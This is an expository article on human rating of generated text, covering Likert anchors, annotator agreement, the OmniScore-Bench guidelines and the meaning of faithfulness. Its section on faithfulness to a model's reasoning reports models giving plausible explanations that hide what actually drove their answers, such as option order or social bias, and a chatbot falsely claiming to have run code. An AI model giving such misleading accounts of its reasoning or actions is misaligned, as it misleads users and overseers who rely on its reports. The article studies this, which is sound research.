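# Human ratings of faithfulness and informativeness in generated text, and how far annotators agree across tasks and languages

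## What annotators see and what they are asked to score

In human evaluation of generated text, people called annotators read what a computer system has written and judge how good it is. They usually record each judgement as a number, and researchers then treat these numbers as the standard for comparing systems.

A translation system puts a passage into another language, a summarisation system shortens an article to a few sentences, and a headline system reduces it to a single line. A paraphrasing system must restate a sentence in other words without changing its meaning. A question-answering system replies to a question, sometimes with no document to draw on. For most of these tasks, the annotator can check the output against the source text the system started from. Question answering is the exception, because a question contains almost none of the information that belongs in the answer.

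An item is one output together with whatever the annotator sees beside it, such as a summary with its article or a translated sentence with the original. Annotators score each item on one or more criteria, which are qualities they judge separately, such as clarity. They usually use a Likert scale, a short ordered scale that most often runs from 1 to 5. van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019), in *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text*, counted the scales in papers from two 2018 conferences and found the five-point version 14 times, simple preference between texts 10 times and two-point scales 6 times. The criteria varied far more. Fluency appeared 13 times, clarity and informativeness three times each, and 25 criteria only once.

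An anchor is a sentence that explains what a point on the rating scale means. Without anchors, each annotator would have to decide this alone. *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (2026) uses a typical set. Each annotator received a spreadsheet of 810 texts in their own language and scored only fluency. A 2 meant that a reader could mostly recover the text's meaning despite frequent errors, and a 3 meant that the meaning was clear but the text had some mistakes or awkward phrasing.

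### Why researchers ask people

Automatic metrics are cheaper than human ratings. The older ones count overlapping words. BLEU, long the default in translation, measures how many word sequences an output shares with a human translation. van der Lee and colleagues point out that a correct but unexpected wording can get a low score, and that texts with quite different errors can get the same score. Studies have also repeatedly found that metric scores fail to track human judgements. van der Lee and colleagues still recommend metrics for day-to-day development, where asking people at every step would cost too much, but they treat human evaluation as the gold standard for overall quality.

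Since 2023 researchers have also been able to ask a large language model for the score. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) traced this change through 3,334 papers on text generation published between 2020 and 2025. The share of papers using an AI judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while the share using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the whole period. Human scores remain just as important, because researchers need them to check whether an AI judge works. Of the 679 papers that used an AI judge, only 254 compared its scores with people's. In a hand-checked subset, the judges correlated moderately well with people on overall quality, but the median correlation for fluency and coherence was around 0.4 or lower.

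Researchers use human scores both to rank the systems that write text and to test (sometimes also train) the automatic evaluators they would like to use in place of people. For the second purpose, Alam, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge*, assembled OmniScore-Bench, which has 8,617 items from all five tasks in Arabic, Assamese, Bengali, English, Hindi and Nepali. They trained a family of small scoring models on about 539,000 items labelled by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and kept the human scores for testing. The best model's scores differed from the human ones by 0.78 of a point on average.

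*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) criticises the general practice of accepting AI judges because their scores correlate with human ones, which is justified only if the people were measuring the right thing. Earlier reviews of the field, which the paper draws on, found criteria without definitions and instructions without examples or clear rating scales, so annotators read the same task in different ways.

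### Agreement, reliability and validity

Agreement is how closely different annotators' scores for the same item match. Reliability is how consistently the ratings distinguish better items from worse ones, whoever does the rating. Validity is whether the ratings measure the quality they are named after.

*Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)*, a paper on medical measurement, warns against the common habit of using "reliability" and "agreement" interchangeably, because the choice between them determines which statistic is appropriate. Suppose one annotator gives four summaries scores of 5, 4, 3 and 2, and another gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1. The annotators rank the summaries in the same order but never give the same summary the same score. As O'Neill (2017) points out in *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers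 and Practitioners*, ratings can be perfectly consistent and still be far apart. If both annotators instead give every summary a 4, they agree completely, but their scores can't be used to tell a good summary from a bad one.

Annotators' scores can agree closely and separate the items well without being valid. If two annotators reward smooth prose when asked to rate faithfulness, their scores measure fluency. Chehbouni and colleagues explain that random error, which makes repeated measurements differ, damages reliability, while systematic error damages validity. A narrower failure of validity occurs when scores cover only part of the quality being rated, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes as measuring an easily measurable subset of it. For example, an annotator might check the names and numbers in a translation but ignore a reversed negation.

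### The OmniScore-Bench sheet

Alam and colleagues print their annotation guidelines. The annotator sees a title, an original text and one summary, and scores only the summary. Annotators should not mark the summary down because the original text is confusing or wrong. In SummEval, an older and much-used set of rated summaries, annotators instead saw five summaries of the same article together and scored them relative to one another. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, later researchers who tested AI judges on SummEval often showed the judge one summary or a pair, and replaced the original 1–5 scale with others such as 1–3 or 1–100. The AI judges' task therefore differed somewhat from the human annotators' task.

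Before scoring, the annotator reads both the source text and the summary. Four scores follow, each from 1 to 5.

Informativeness is how far the summary gives relevant, complete, correct and useful information for its context, so a summary loses marks if it is vague or omits a critical detail. Clarity is how well the summary conveys its meaning. Alam and colleagues include both fluency and conciseness in clarity, so an annotator can mark down a grammatical summary for being too long. Plausibility is whether the summary makes sense and is reasonable in context, which means it is coherent, logical, factually correct and consistent with the input. Faithfulness is how accurately the summary reflects the source, without adding anything unrelated, omitting anything crucial or misrepresenting facts. All of these definitions except clarity therefore include correctness.

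Every point on every scale has its own anchor. In paraphrase they run as follows.

| Score | Informativeness | Clarity | Plausibility | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing relevant or meaningful; major errors or gaps | Hard or impossible to follow; badly built or very repetitive | Illogical, off the subject or plainly wrong | Largely unrelated to the source, or misstates it |
| 2 | Very little content; many important details absent, unclear or inaccurate | Partly understandable; much ambiguity, awkwardness or padding | Some link to the context, with major flaws of logic or fact | Touches on relevant matter, but much is misleading or absent |
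| 3 | Some relevant detail; lacks depth, accuracy or completeness | Understandable on the whole, perhaps with effort; minor faults or needless length | Partly logical; some content incomplete, questionable or incorrect | Some elements right, alongside errors, omissions or partial distortion |
| 4 | Most key points, in good detail and correct | Easy to read; little ambiguity; reasonably concise | Sensible and correct; mostly consistent with the context | Main points and intent accurate; no major error or omission |
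| 5 | Exceptionally detailed, accurate and complete | Effortless to read; precise and concise | Fully logical and accurate; strongly in line with the context | Full meaning preserved; every important aspect covered; no errors |

OmniScore-Bench gives its annotators more guidance than many get. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a seven-point scale in three overlapping bands, 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 7, so a 3 belongs both to "very bad" and to "OK, but not good enough". The OmniScore-Bench anchors do not overlap, but they use many words of degree. The difference between a 3 and a 4 for faithfulness depends on whether an error or omission is "major", and annotators have to decide that alone because the guidelines contain no scored examples. A 3 on clarity is oddly labelled "Neutral", which suggests having no opinion, although the description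 underneath is of a text with minor faults.

Along with the anchors, annotators get general instructions to follow the criteria, set personal preference aside, and consider whether the summary does what the task requires, for example by capturing the key points of the original. Two further instructions matter more for the scores. Annotators are told to apply each criterion independently, without letting a good or bad overall impression affect all four scores. A fluent summary full of false statements should therefore score high for clarity and low for faithfulness. They are also told to use the full scale, giving low or high scores whenever the text warrants them, because scores clustered at one or two points give little information about which items are better. Even so, most of the OmniScore-Bench scores were 4s and 5s.

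The guidelines also say that annotators must lower the faithfulness score when a summary introduces new information that the source does not support, but they do not specify by how much.

All of this wording concerns "the summary", although Alam and colleagues used the same four criteria for five tasks. The description of the item closely fits only one of their datasets, XL-Sum, a collection of BBC articles and summaries. Its page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, lists title, text and summary among its fields. XL-Sum supplied 2,037 of the 8,617 items. The other 6,580 are translations, headlines, answers and paraphrases, and the printed guidelines do not specify what replaces the "original text" when the item is, for example, a question in Nepali and its answer. A few anchors look as if they came from guidelines meant for more than summaries. The lowest point for informativeness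 refers to failing to address "the question or context", and the highest refers to "the prompt or context". GPT-4.1 received separate instructions for each task when it labelled the training data. Perhaps the human annotators also had versions adapted to their task, but the paper prints only one version.

It is also unclear who or what wrote the rated texts. The team sampled roughly 500 items from each original test set and did not name any system as the source of the outputs. Several of these datasets include human work. FLORES, the translation set, consists of professional translations, and people wrote or edited the answers in MultiNativQA, the main question-answering set. Some of the scores may therefore be for human writing. The study could still measure agreement, but annotators would have had less room to disagree, because competent texts tend to get the same high marks.

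### Two annotators and an average

Two annotators scored each item independently. Alam and colleagues recruited them separately for each language, paid them through an outside company, and describe the number as a compromise between quality and budget. Two is at the low end, since Van der Lee and colleagues cite advice that difficult judgements need at least three annotators, and they consider most evaluations of generated text difficult. In an earlier study of machine-written explanations of propaganda, three people scored each explanation on the same four criteria, using a five-point scale, according to *ProBel* (2026), a dataset paper that builds on that study.

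In OmniScore-Bench, an item's final score on each criterion is the mean of the two annotators' scores, which the paper calls ground truth. No one adjudicates disagreements, so a 5 and a 2 become 3.5. In *ProBel*, by contrast, an expert reviewed the annotations and resolved disagreements about which propaganda techniques an article contained.

Averaging two whole-number scores between 1 and 5 gives a result in half-point steps and discards the distance between the scores. An average of 3 may come from two 3s, from a 2 and a 4, or from a 1 and a 5. In the last case, one annotator found the text wholly unfaithful and the other found it flawless, but the ground truth is a score that neither gave. O'Neill makes the general point that the mean may be a misleading summary when consensus is low. Averaging relies on the annotators broadly agreeing, so the agreement figure belongs beside the average.

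### A worked example

The following article and summary are invented, and the article's title is "Harbour bridge to close to cars".

> **Source text:** Eastmere council voted on Tuesday to close the old harbour bridge to cars from 1 May. Engineers had found corrosion in two of its main supports. Pedestrians and cyclists will still be able to cross during the repairs.

> **Summary:** Eastmere will close its harbour bridge to cars in May for repairs costing £2 million, after engineers found corrosion in its supports.

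The summary includes one unsupported detail, the £2 million, and omits one fact, that people can still cross on foot or by bicycle. Two careful annotators might score it like this.

| Criterion | Annotator A | Annotator B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 4: most key points are there and clear | 3: relevant detail, but incomplete without the news that the crossing stays open | 3.5 |
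| Clarity | 4: easy to read, though one sentence carries a lot | 5: effortless and concise | 4.5 |
| Plausibility | 5: fully logical, and £2 million is a believable price for a bridge repair | 3: partly questionable, because nothing in the article backs the figure | 4 |
| Faithfulness | 4: main points accurate, with no major error or omission | 3: correct elements alongside an error and an omission | 3.5 |

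Both annotators read the material correctly, noticed the £2 million and followed the rule about unsupported information. A took one point off a faithfulness score of 5 because of the figure. B thought that the figure and the missing sentence together matched the anchor for a 3, which explicitly mentions errors and omissions. They disagree only on whether an invented price is a major error. A newspaper editor would probably say it is, but someone who only wants to know whether to take another route to work might not care.

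The scores differ most on plausibility, and for a different reason. A took the criterion to mean that the sentence is believable as it stands, while B took it to mean that the sentence is consistent with the input, and the guidelines support both readings. B therefore marked the summary down twice for the same £2 million, once under plausibility and once under faithfulness. B also counted the omission twice, because the definitions of informativeness and faithfulness both mention leaving out important details. This is compatible with the instruction to judge each criterion independently, since an annotator can score each criterion separately and still find that one flaw is relevant to two of them.

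The summary averages 3.5 for both informativeness and faithfulness. A researcher who sees only these averages cannot tell whether the summary contains invented information, omits something, or both.

### Other ways of asking

The simplest alternative is a yes-or-no question. If asked whether the summary contains anything that the article does not support, A and B would both answer yes. This would remove their one-point difference over faithfulness, but also any information about how serious the problem is. Some schemes combine scales with yes-or-no questions. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of Russian-speaking language models, uses a scale of 0, 1 and 2 for most criteria and a binary indicator for major violations. It captures finer distinctions through many criteria rather than detailed anchors.

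In a ranking task, annotators put two or more outputs in order instead of giving each an absolute score. Reiter's lecture *Human Evaluation* describes a study of marine weather forecasts that tried both ranking and rating with people who worked in the offshore oil industry. In one experiment, they saw two forecasts from the same data and chose the better one on each criterion. In the other, they rated a single forecast. Annotators who rank texts don't have to decide what a 4 means, but the top-ranked text may still be poor. Reiter prefers ranking to rating, but thinks neither works very well when language models write at close to human quality.

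By default, Reiter has annotators mark specific errors, because he considers this more objective. In one project, three people checked each computer-written basketball report against the match statistics, marked every mistake and assigned it a category such as name, number or word. Disagreements were settled by majority. One report gave the Memphis Grizzlies a record of 5–2 when the table showed 5–0, and a 59–42 first-half lead when they had trailed 46–52. Marks like these show a developer what to fix, which a faithfulness score of 2 does not. They cost more to collect, and they work better for errors in the text than for omissions. In the Eastmere summary, an annotator could easily underline the £2 million, but not the missing pedestrians and cyclists. An error-marking scheme would need a separate step to catch them.

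## Where the four criteria come from and what faithfulness is measured against

Alam and colleagues credit their four criteria to studies of explanations, short texts that give the reasons for a verdict, such as why a tweet is hateful. Readers can check a summary against its source article, but they can't directly read the language model's decision behind an explanation. Researchers who study explanations therefore use "faithfulness" to mean something quite different from what annotators check in a summary.

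### Criteria borrowed from studies of explanations

Alam and colleagues cite three works when they introduce the rating scheme. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's early large language model GPT-3 explain 100 tweets, and surveyed 2,400 people about the tweets and explanations. In *Chain of Explanation*, Huang, Kwak and An (2022) trained smaller models to explain tweets whose hatefulness is only implied, and hired three research assistants to rate the explanations. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, by Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), is a position paper on how far people should trust a model's account of its own reasoning, and collected no ratings.

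| OmniScore-Bench criterion | Closest match in Wang and colleagues (1 to 5) | Closest match in Huang and colleagues (1 to 7) | Closest match in Agarwal and colleagues (definitions only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | Gives new information, such as background or context | Gives relevant information on why readers should see the tweet as hateful | None |
| Clarity | Fluency: follows the rules of grammar and structure | Expresses its meaning clearly | None |
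| Plausibility | Persuasiveness: seems convincing. Soundness: seems valid and logical | None | Fits human reasoning and understanding |
| Faithfulness | None | None | Accurately represents the model's reasoning |

None of the three works used all four criteria or contains a human rating of faithfulness. Alam and colleagues also credit a fourth source, *MemeIntel* (Kmainasi, Hasnat and colleagues, 2025), which studied explanations of why a meme is hateful or propagandistic. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026), which reuses those explanations, reports that annotators scored them on all four criteria and gave an average of about 4 out of 5. Alam is also an author of *MemeIntel*, so the combination may well be the group's own.

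Huang and colleagues took informativeness and clarity from earlier studies of data-to-text generation, in which a system turns structured data into sentences. *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans* (Huang, Kwak and colleagues, 2024) later applied the same two criteria to explanations that people had written. The criteria carry over easily because a reader can judge them from the text and its context, whether a person or a system wrote it.

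Even so, a criterion with the same name can mean different things. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, an explanation is more informative if it adds background. In one of their examples, GPT-3 linked a tweet about banning Nazis to a recent controversy over Twitter's bans. The tweet, as printed in the paper, doesn't mention any controversy, but three annotators gave the explanation an average of 4.0 for informativeness. If a summary of the tweet included the same sentence, the OmniScore-Bench guidelines would require a lower faithfulness score.

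The meaning of plausibility also changed. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, uses it as a synonym for persuasiveness: a plausible explanation seems logical and coherent to its audience, whether or not it is correct. In the OmniScore-Bench guidelines, a plausible text must also be factually correct. Wang and colleagues found that explanations can seem sound and persuasive even when they defend the wrong verdict. They asked GPT-3 to explain why each tweet was hateful and, separately, why it was not. For tweets that earlier annotators had mostly labelled non-hateful, explanations for the wrong verdict averaged 3.49 for soundness and 3.37 for persuasiveness, while those for the right verdict averaged 3.14 and 3.03. When GPT-3 had to reason step by step, the gaps almost disappeared, but explanations for the right verdict still did not score higher. Overall, the explanations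 led people to misjudge about 20% of the tweets.

*Learn Before You Judge* (2026) still uses nearly the same criteria as Wang and colleagues in its instructions to an AI judge, with "readability" in place of fluency. Soundness originally concerned how an argument seems to a reader. In this version it also requires consistency with the meme and with a human-written explanation, which makes it partly a comparison with a reference text.

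### Faithfulness to a model's reasoning

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's decision. They define plausibility as how convincing people find the explanation. They argue that human judgement should play no part in evaluating this kind of faithfulness. To check an explanation against the model's reasoning, annotators would already have to know that reasoning, and if they knew it, they wouldn't need the explanation. For the same reason, people can't write reference explanations. Annotators can judge only whether an explanation makes sense to them, so their scores measure plausibility.

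Knowing the right answer doesn't help annotators judge faithfulness either. A faithful explanation of a wrong decision has to show the bad reasoning behind it, and annotators who expect good reasoning will probably mark the explanation down.

Agarwal and colleagues reproduce a case in which a model had to decide whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" was plausible. When option B was "plausible", the model chose B and explained that throw-ins are common in football. With the options swapped, it chose B again but explained that midfielders like Silva don't usually take throws. Someone who saw only one of these explanations might give it a respectable score. Only comparing the two suggests that the order of the options influenced the answer, which neither explanation mentions.

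Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation potentially the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation shows how the model reached it. Agarwal and colleagues give a medical example in which a model predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy. The explanation lists white blood cell count and serotonin levels, but the prediction actually depends on the weekday of the appointment or the time since the last visit. The doctor accepts the prediction because the stated reasons are medically sensible, whereas an odd explanation would have given the doctor a reason to check.

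The danger of a plausible but unfaithful explanation depends on what the reader wants to know. A student who asks for the value of 5! needs to see 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, even if the model retrieved a memorized answer. Agarwal and colleagues accept that plausibility matters more than faithfulness here, because the student wants to learn about factorials rather than about the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue against measuring faithfulness by whether explanations help people make better decisions, a test that would avoid direct ratings. Their example is an invented system that highlights random words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, but the highlighting would not show which parts of the text had influenced the model.

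Agreement between annotators doesn't establish that an explanation is faithful either. In *MemeLogos* (2026), three annotators rated the faithfulness of a model's written reasoning about 1,000 memes, and Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure on which 1 is perfect, was 0.79. But annotators can agree on how well the reasoning fits a meme without knowing whether the model used it. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) offers some evidence that plausibility and faithfulness go together, since models with more plausible explanations also did better on a computed measure of faithfulness. However, the sample was small, and the plausibility scores came from GPT-4o rather than from people. An annotator also can't use a correlation across models to determine whether a particular explanation is faithful.

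To measure this kind of faithfulness, researchers therefore experiment on the model. Matton (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, changes concepts in the question, estimates how much each one affects the answer, and compares the influential concepts with those the explanation implies were influential. The method found explanations that hid the influence of social bias. Such tests are indirect, and what they measure is open to dispute. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, follow earlier work in arguing that many such tests measure self-consistency, the agreement between what influenced the answer and what the explanation relies on.

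### Faithfulness to a source text

Jacovi and Goldberg's objection depends on the standard being hidden. For a summary or translation, the standard is a text that the annotator can read. In the Eastmere example, both annotators could search the article for the £2 million and find that it wasn't there, without knowing how the system came up with the figure. If a system guesses a detail and the article happens to confirm it, the detail is still faithful to the source.

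Annotators can still misjudge faithfulness, for example by overlooking a sentence in a long article or misunderstanding one of the languages in a translation. More time or a better-qualified annotator can reduce such mistakes, but even careful reading can't reveal the computation behind a model's answer.

*Making Sense of the Unsensible* (2025) avoids the ambiguity by using "faithfulness" only for a model's internal process and "truthfulness" for agreement with external facts or the input's content. By these definitions, most of what OmniScore-Bench calls faithfulness would be truthfulness.

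OmniScore-Bench keeps some of the older meaning, however. Its guidelines define faithfulness as how accurately the summary reflects "the source information or reasoning", and the anchor for a score of 5 mentions preserving "the original meaning or reasoning". If the source is an opinion column, an annotator can reasonably take "reasoning" to mean the columnist's argument and check whether the summary preserves it. If the item is an answer that ends with "because" and a reason, the annotator can judge whether the reason is a good one, but not whether it led the model to the answer. Some answers may also have been written by people, in which case there was no model reasoning to reflect.

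The guidelines also list honesty, along with completeness and correctness, as part of faithfulness. Honesty normally concerns what a writer believes, which an annotator can't see either. Alam and colleagues give a more usable version in their instructions to GPT-4.1 for scoring chatbot replies. Under those instructions, a reply loses marks if the chatbot claims to have run the user's code when it couldn't have. Anyone who knows what the chatbot can do can check that claim.

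### How the reference point changes by task

Alam and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 task-specific instructions that are clearer than the guidelines for human annotators about what to check each output against. The reference for faithfulness changes from task to task.

| Output | What GPT-4.1 received with it | What a faithful output had to match |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | The article and, where available, its title | The article, which must support every meaningful claim |
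| Translation | The original text | The original's meaning, names, numbers and relations, without outside knowledge |
| Paraphrase | The original sentence | The original's full meaning, without outside knowledge |
| Answer | The question | General knowledge: the answer should probably be correct and not misleading |
| Headline | The article | General knowledge, despite the presence of the article |
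| Chatbot reply | The user's message | The user's request and the information in the conversation |

Even when there is a source, the comparison depends on the task. GPT-4.1 checked summaries mainly for claims that the article didn't support, because a summary has to leave things out. With paraphrases, it also had to check for missing parts of the original, because a paraphrase should keep everything.

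GPT-4.1 judged the faithfulness of answers using only the question and its own general knowledge. It had to lower the score if it was unsure whether a claim was correct, so an obscure but correct answer could lose marks. For MultiNativQA, whose questions often concern local matters, an answer could gain marks by admitting uncertainty and referring the reader to official sources. Such advice may be useful to the person asking, but in a translation it would be an unsupported addition.

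The headline instructions look like a mistake. GPT-4.1 received the article, but the instructions said that no source was available and that it should use general knowledge. They also contain phrases such as "does not candidate_headline the query", which suggests that someone adapted the question-answering instructions by replacing "answer" with "candidate_headline" throughout. GPT-4.1 may still have compared the headlines with the articles, because the instructions also required that a headline not be misleading "for the query", and the query was the article. The scores don't show which standard it applied. The problem affects all 35,724 headlines in the training and development data.

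Alam and colleagues acknowledge that the faithfulness criterion varies with the available input. They still trained their scoring models to predict one faithfulness score for every task, without labelling which task each item came from, so that the models would learn features of quality that all the tasks share. A model may be able to infer the task from the layout of the text, but it still has to learn from scores that mean "the source supports this" for some items and "this is probably true" for others.

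These instructions applied only to GPT-4.1. The printed guidelines contain no similar rule, so people rating answers presumably relied on what they knew or could look up.

### Supported, true, or both

A claim can be true without being supported by the source. Suppose Eastmere council did set aside £2 million for the bridge, but announced it at a meeting that the article didn't cover. The summary's figure would be correct, but an annotator comparing the summary with the article should still lower the faithfulness score. GPT-4.1's instructions for summaries explicitly penalise numbers, dates and names that don't appear in the source.

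A false statement can also be faithful. Suppose the newspaper misprinted the date and the bridge actually closes to cars on 1 June. The summary's statement that it will close in May is then false, but it is faithful because the article supports it. Similarly, if a text says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a faithful translation has to repeat the error. Correcting Sydney to Canberra would make the translation less faithful.

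Faithfulness to a model's reasoning doesn't guarantee truth either, because an explanation can rely on the same evidence that led the model to a wrong answer. Admoni and colleagues measured whether the words in a question that influenced a model's answer also influenced its explanation. The match was about as close for wrong answers as for right ones. Across four sets of questions and two models, the average difference never exceeded 1.1 points on a scale where 100 is a perfect match.

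The OmniScore-Bench guidelines for human annotators don't clearly separate whether a summary is supported by its source from whether it is true. A faithful summary must not "misrepresent facts", and a 5 requires no errors, but annotators have to decide whether an error copied from the source counts. Plausibility requires a summary to be both factually correct and consistent with the input, and a summary that repeats a mistake in the article can't be both. An annotator who lives in Eastmere and knows that the bridge closes in June might mark the summary down, while one with only the article would have no reason to.

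## How far the four criteria overlap

Alam and colleagues' guidelines for human annotators include correctness in every criterion except clarity, and completeness in both informativeness and faithfulness. An annotator who follows the wording exactly can therefore lower three scores for a single factual error.

Suppose the Eastmere summary claimed that the bridge would close to pedestrians as well as cars, which the article contradicts. This error would lower the rating for informativeness because the information is incorrect, for plausibility because the summary is inconsistent with the input, and for faithfulness because the summary misrepresents a fact. It would not be a reason to change the rating for clarity.

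The overlap affects any average across the criteria, including the overall score that Alam and colleagues report. If a factual error lowers an otherwise perfect summary's ratings by two points on each of three criteria, the overall score drops from 5 to 3.5. If bad grammar lowers only the clarity rating by two points, the overall score drops to 4.5. The factual error thus counts three times as much as the grammatical one, though probably nobody intended this.

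Some anchors increase the overlap. The anchor for a 2 on informativeness mentions details that are "unclear", so clumsy writing can lower the informativeness score as well as the clarity score. The anchor for a 3 on plausibility mentions incomplete content, so annotators can penalise an omission under a third criterion.

### The narrower definitions given to GPT-4.1

Alam and colleagues separated the criteria much more sharply when they had GPT-4.1 label the training data. For summaries, informativeness meant only how well the summary covered the most important points of the source. They told GPT-4.1 to consider whether the source supported the claims only when it judged faithfulness. Plausibility meant that the summary made sense in itself, so a summary could be plausible but unfaithful.

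| Defect in a summary | Scores it can lower under the human guidelines | Scores it can lower under GPT-4.1's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Omits an important point | Informativeness and faithfulness, perhaps plausibility | Informativeness |
| Invents a detail | Faithfulness; plausibility if the annotator considers the detail inconsistent with the source; informativeness if it is also wrong | Faithfulness |
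| Contradicts the source | Informativeness, plausibility and faithfulness | Faithfulness |
| Contradicts itself | Plausibility, and usually informativeness and faithfulness, since one of the statements must be wrong | Plausibility, and usually faithfulness |
| Has bad grammar | Clarity; informativeness if details become unclear | Clarity |
| Is too long-winded | Clarity | Clarity |

Under GPT-4.1's instructions, the invented £2 million in the original Eastmere summary would lower only the faithfulness score, and the failure to mention pedestrians and cyclists would lower only the informativeness score. A researcher could then tell from the scores which kind of problem the summary had.

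The criteria overlap more for other tasks. A paraphrase that drops a key detail loses marks for both informativeness and faithfulness. Only the instructions for translations and chatbot replies explicitly forbid penalising the same fault twice. In translation, missing content counts mainly against informativeness, and wrong or added content against faithfulness. However, a later line in the translation instructions requires GPT-4.1 to explain omissions in its comments on faithfulness.

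The average scores are what one would expect from the difference in wording. GPT-4.1's averages for the training summaries ranged from 1.62 for informativeness to 4.58 for plausibility, while the human averages for the test summaries ranged from 4.15 to 4.41. For paraphrases, GPT-4.1's averages ranged from 2.70 to 4.72 and the human ones from 3.60 to 3.95. However, people and GPT-4.1 scored different items here, and criteria with similar averages can still differ widely on individual items. Alam and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's labels with human ones on a smaller shared set and found strong agreement, but they report only one figure for all four criteria combined.

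The mismatch may have hurt the scoring models trained on GPT-4.1's labels. The best of them was off by 1.09 points on summaries, compared with 0.86 or less on every other task. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was not trained on those labels, did worse than that model on the other four tasks but better on summaries, with an error of 0.91. The trained model may have learned to give summaries low informativeness scores, while the human annotators rated most of them informative. Alam and colleagues don't break the errors down by criterion, so this is a guess.

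### Two criteria instead of four

Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025), in *Beyond N-Grams*, collected human ratings of summaries in eight languages. Most of the articles came from XL-Sum, which also supplied the summaries in OmniScore-Bench. They first tried the four criteria of *SummEval* (2020): relevance, consistency, fluency and coherence. *Neural Text Summarization* (2019), an earlier study with the same criteria, defines relevance as the selection of important content, consistency as factual alignment with the source, fluency as the quality of individual sentences, and coherence as the quality of all the sentences together.

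These definitions overlap less than the ones in OmniScore-Bench, but agreement between annotators was still close to zero. Mondshine and colleagues took this to mean that annotators struggled to distinguish the four criteria. Their main study kept two of them, coherence (grammar and readability) and completeness (how well the summary captured the main ideas). Three people scored each summary from 1 to 4. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level, averaged 0.40 for coherence and 0.47 for completeness.

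Using fewer criteria may not explain all of this improvement. Scores had clustered together in an earlier round, so the researchers deliberately damaged a third of the summaries in the main study. People can easily tell a damaged summary from a good one, and alpha tends to rise when the items differ more in quality. Mondshine and colleagues also mention the near-zero result only in their discussion of limitations, without giving the number of summaries or annotators. The near-zero result is a reason to run a pilot before using four criteria, but it is weak evidence that people can't tell them apart.

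Dropping two criteria also left it unclear which remaining criterion covered factual errors. One way of damaging a summary was to swap names. In the paper's example, a sentence about Joe Biden meeting Britney Spears at a charity event becomes one that calls Spears a former president. Mondshine and colleagues treated this as damage to completeness, although the summary can still convey the article's main idea. An annotator who noticed the swap would have had to decide whether to lower the score for completeness, coherence or neither.

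### Correlations between criteria

If annotators gave every criterion the same score, the extra criteria would add nothing. Researchers can measure this overlap by correlating the scores. *WIDAR* (2022), which proposes an automatic metric for summaries, reports correlations between human scores for the four criteria that Mondshine and colleagues tried first. It uses Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently two criteria put pairs of summaries in the same order. Tau is 1 if the order is always the same and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

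Coherence and relevance had a tau of 0.53, while the other five pairs of criteria had values between 0.23 and 0.38. If ties are ignored, a tau of 0.53 means that the two criteria put roughly three quarters of the pairs of rated items in the same order. A tau of 0.23 means they do so for just over 60% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

*WIDAR* attributes the higher figure to repetition. A summary that repeats itself is less coherent and has less room for relevant content, so an annotator can reasonably lower both scores. Removing the part of the metric that accounts for repetition affected its results on both criteria, which supports this explanation.

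*Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) compares human scores across several tasks and finds that most correlations between criteria are below 0.5. In image captioning, for example, thoroughness and correctness correlate at 0.41. The correlations are higher for interestingness and enjoyability in dialogue (0.76) and for fluency and adequacy in translation (0.69). Adequacy is how much of the original's meaning the translation conveys, so it is close to faithfulness.

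Low correlations don't prove that annotators separated the criteria, because careless or inconsistent scoring also lowers them. If the random errors in two sets of scores are independent, the correlation that a researcher observes is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first scores × reliability of the second scores).

If two qualities had a true correlation of 0.8 and both sets of scores had a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation would be only 0.4. Noise in the scores could thus lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that the qualities were largely separate.

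### The halo effect

High correlations between criteria are ambiguous too. Good systems may produce texts that are both clear and faithful, which would raise both scores. Or annotators may let one overall impression of a text influence every score, which psychologists call the halo effect.

Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, argue that text from language models is especially likely to mislead annotators because it is so fluent. Psychological studies have found that people are more likely to believe information that is easy to process, so an annotator who reads a smooth summary may give it a high faithfulness score without checking every claim. The risk is greatest for criteria that require detailed inspection, such as truthfulness and factual completeness. Nine of the 19 papers they sampled from leading medical journals used Likert scales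 to evaluate whether a model's output was factually correct and complete.

Their position paper explains why the halo effect is likely but doesn't measure its size in ratings of generated text. They recommend splitting a text into individual facts and checking each one. In the Eastmere summary, an annotator would check separately that the bridge will close to cars, that it will close in May, that repairs will cost £2 million and that engineers found corrosion. The third claim fails however well the sentence reads. This method can't replace coherence ratings, though, because coherence depends on how the facts fit together.

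Mondshine and colleagues suspected a halo effect in their data. They compared summaries by GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and in every language the model that ranked higher for coherence also ranked higher for completeness. But the same pattern would appear if one model wrote better summaries in that language.

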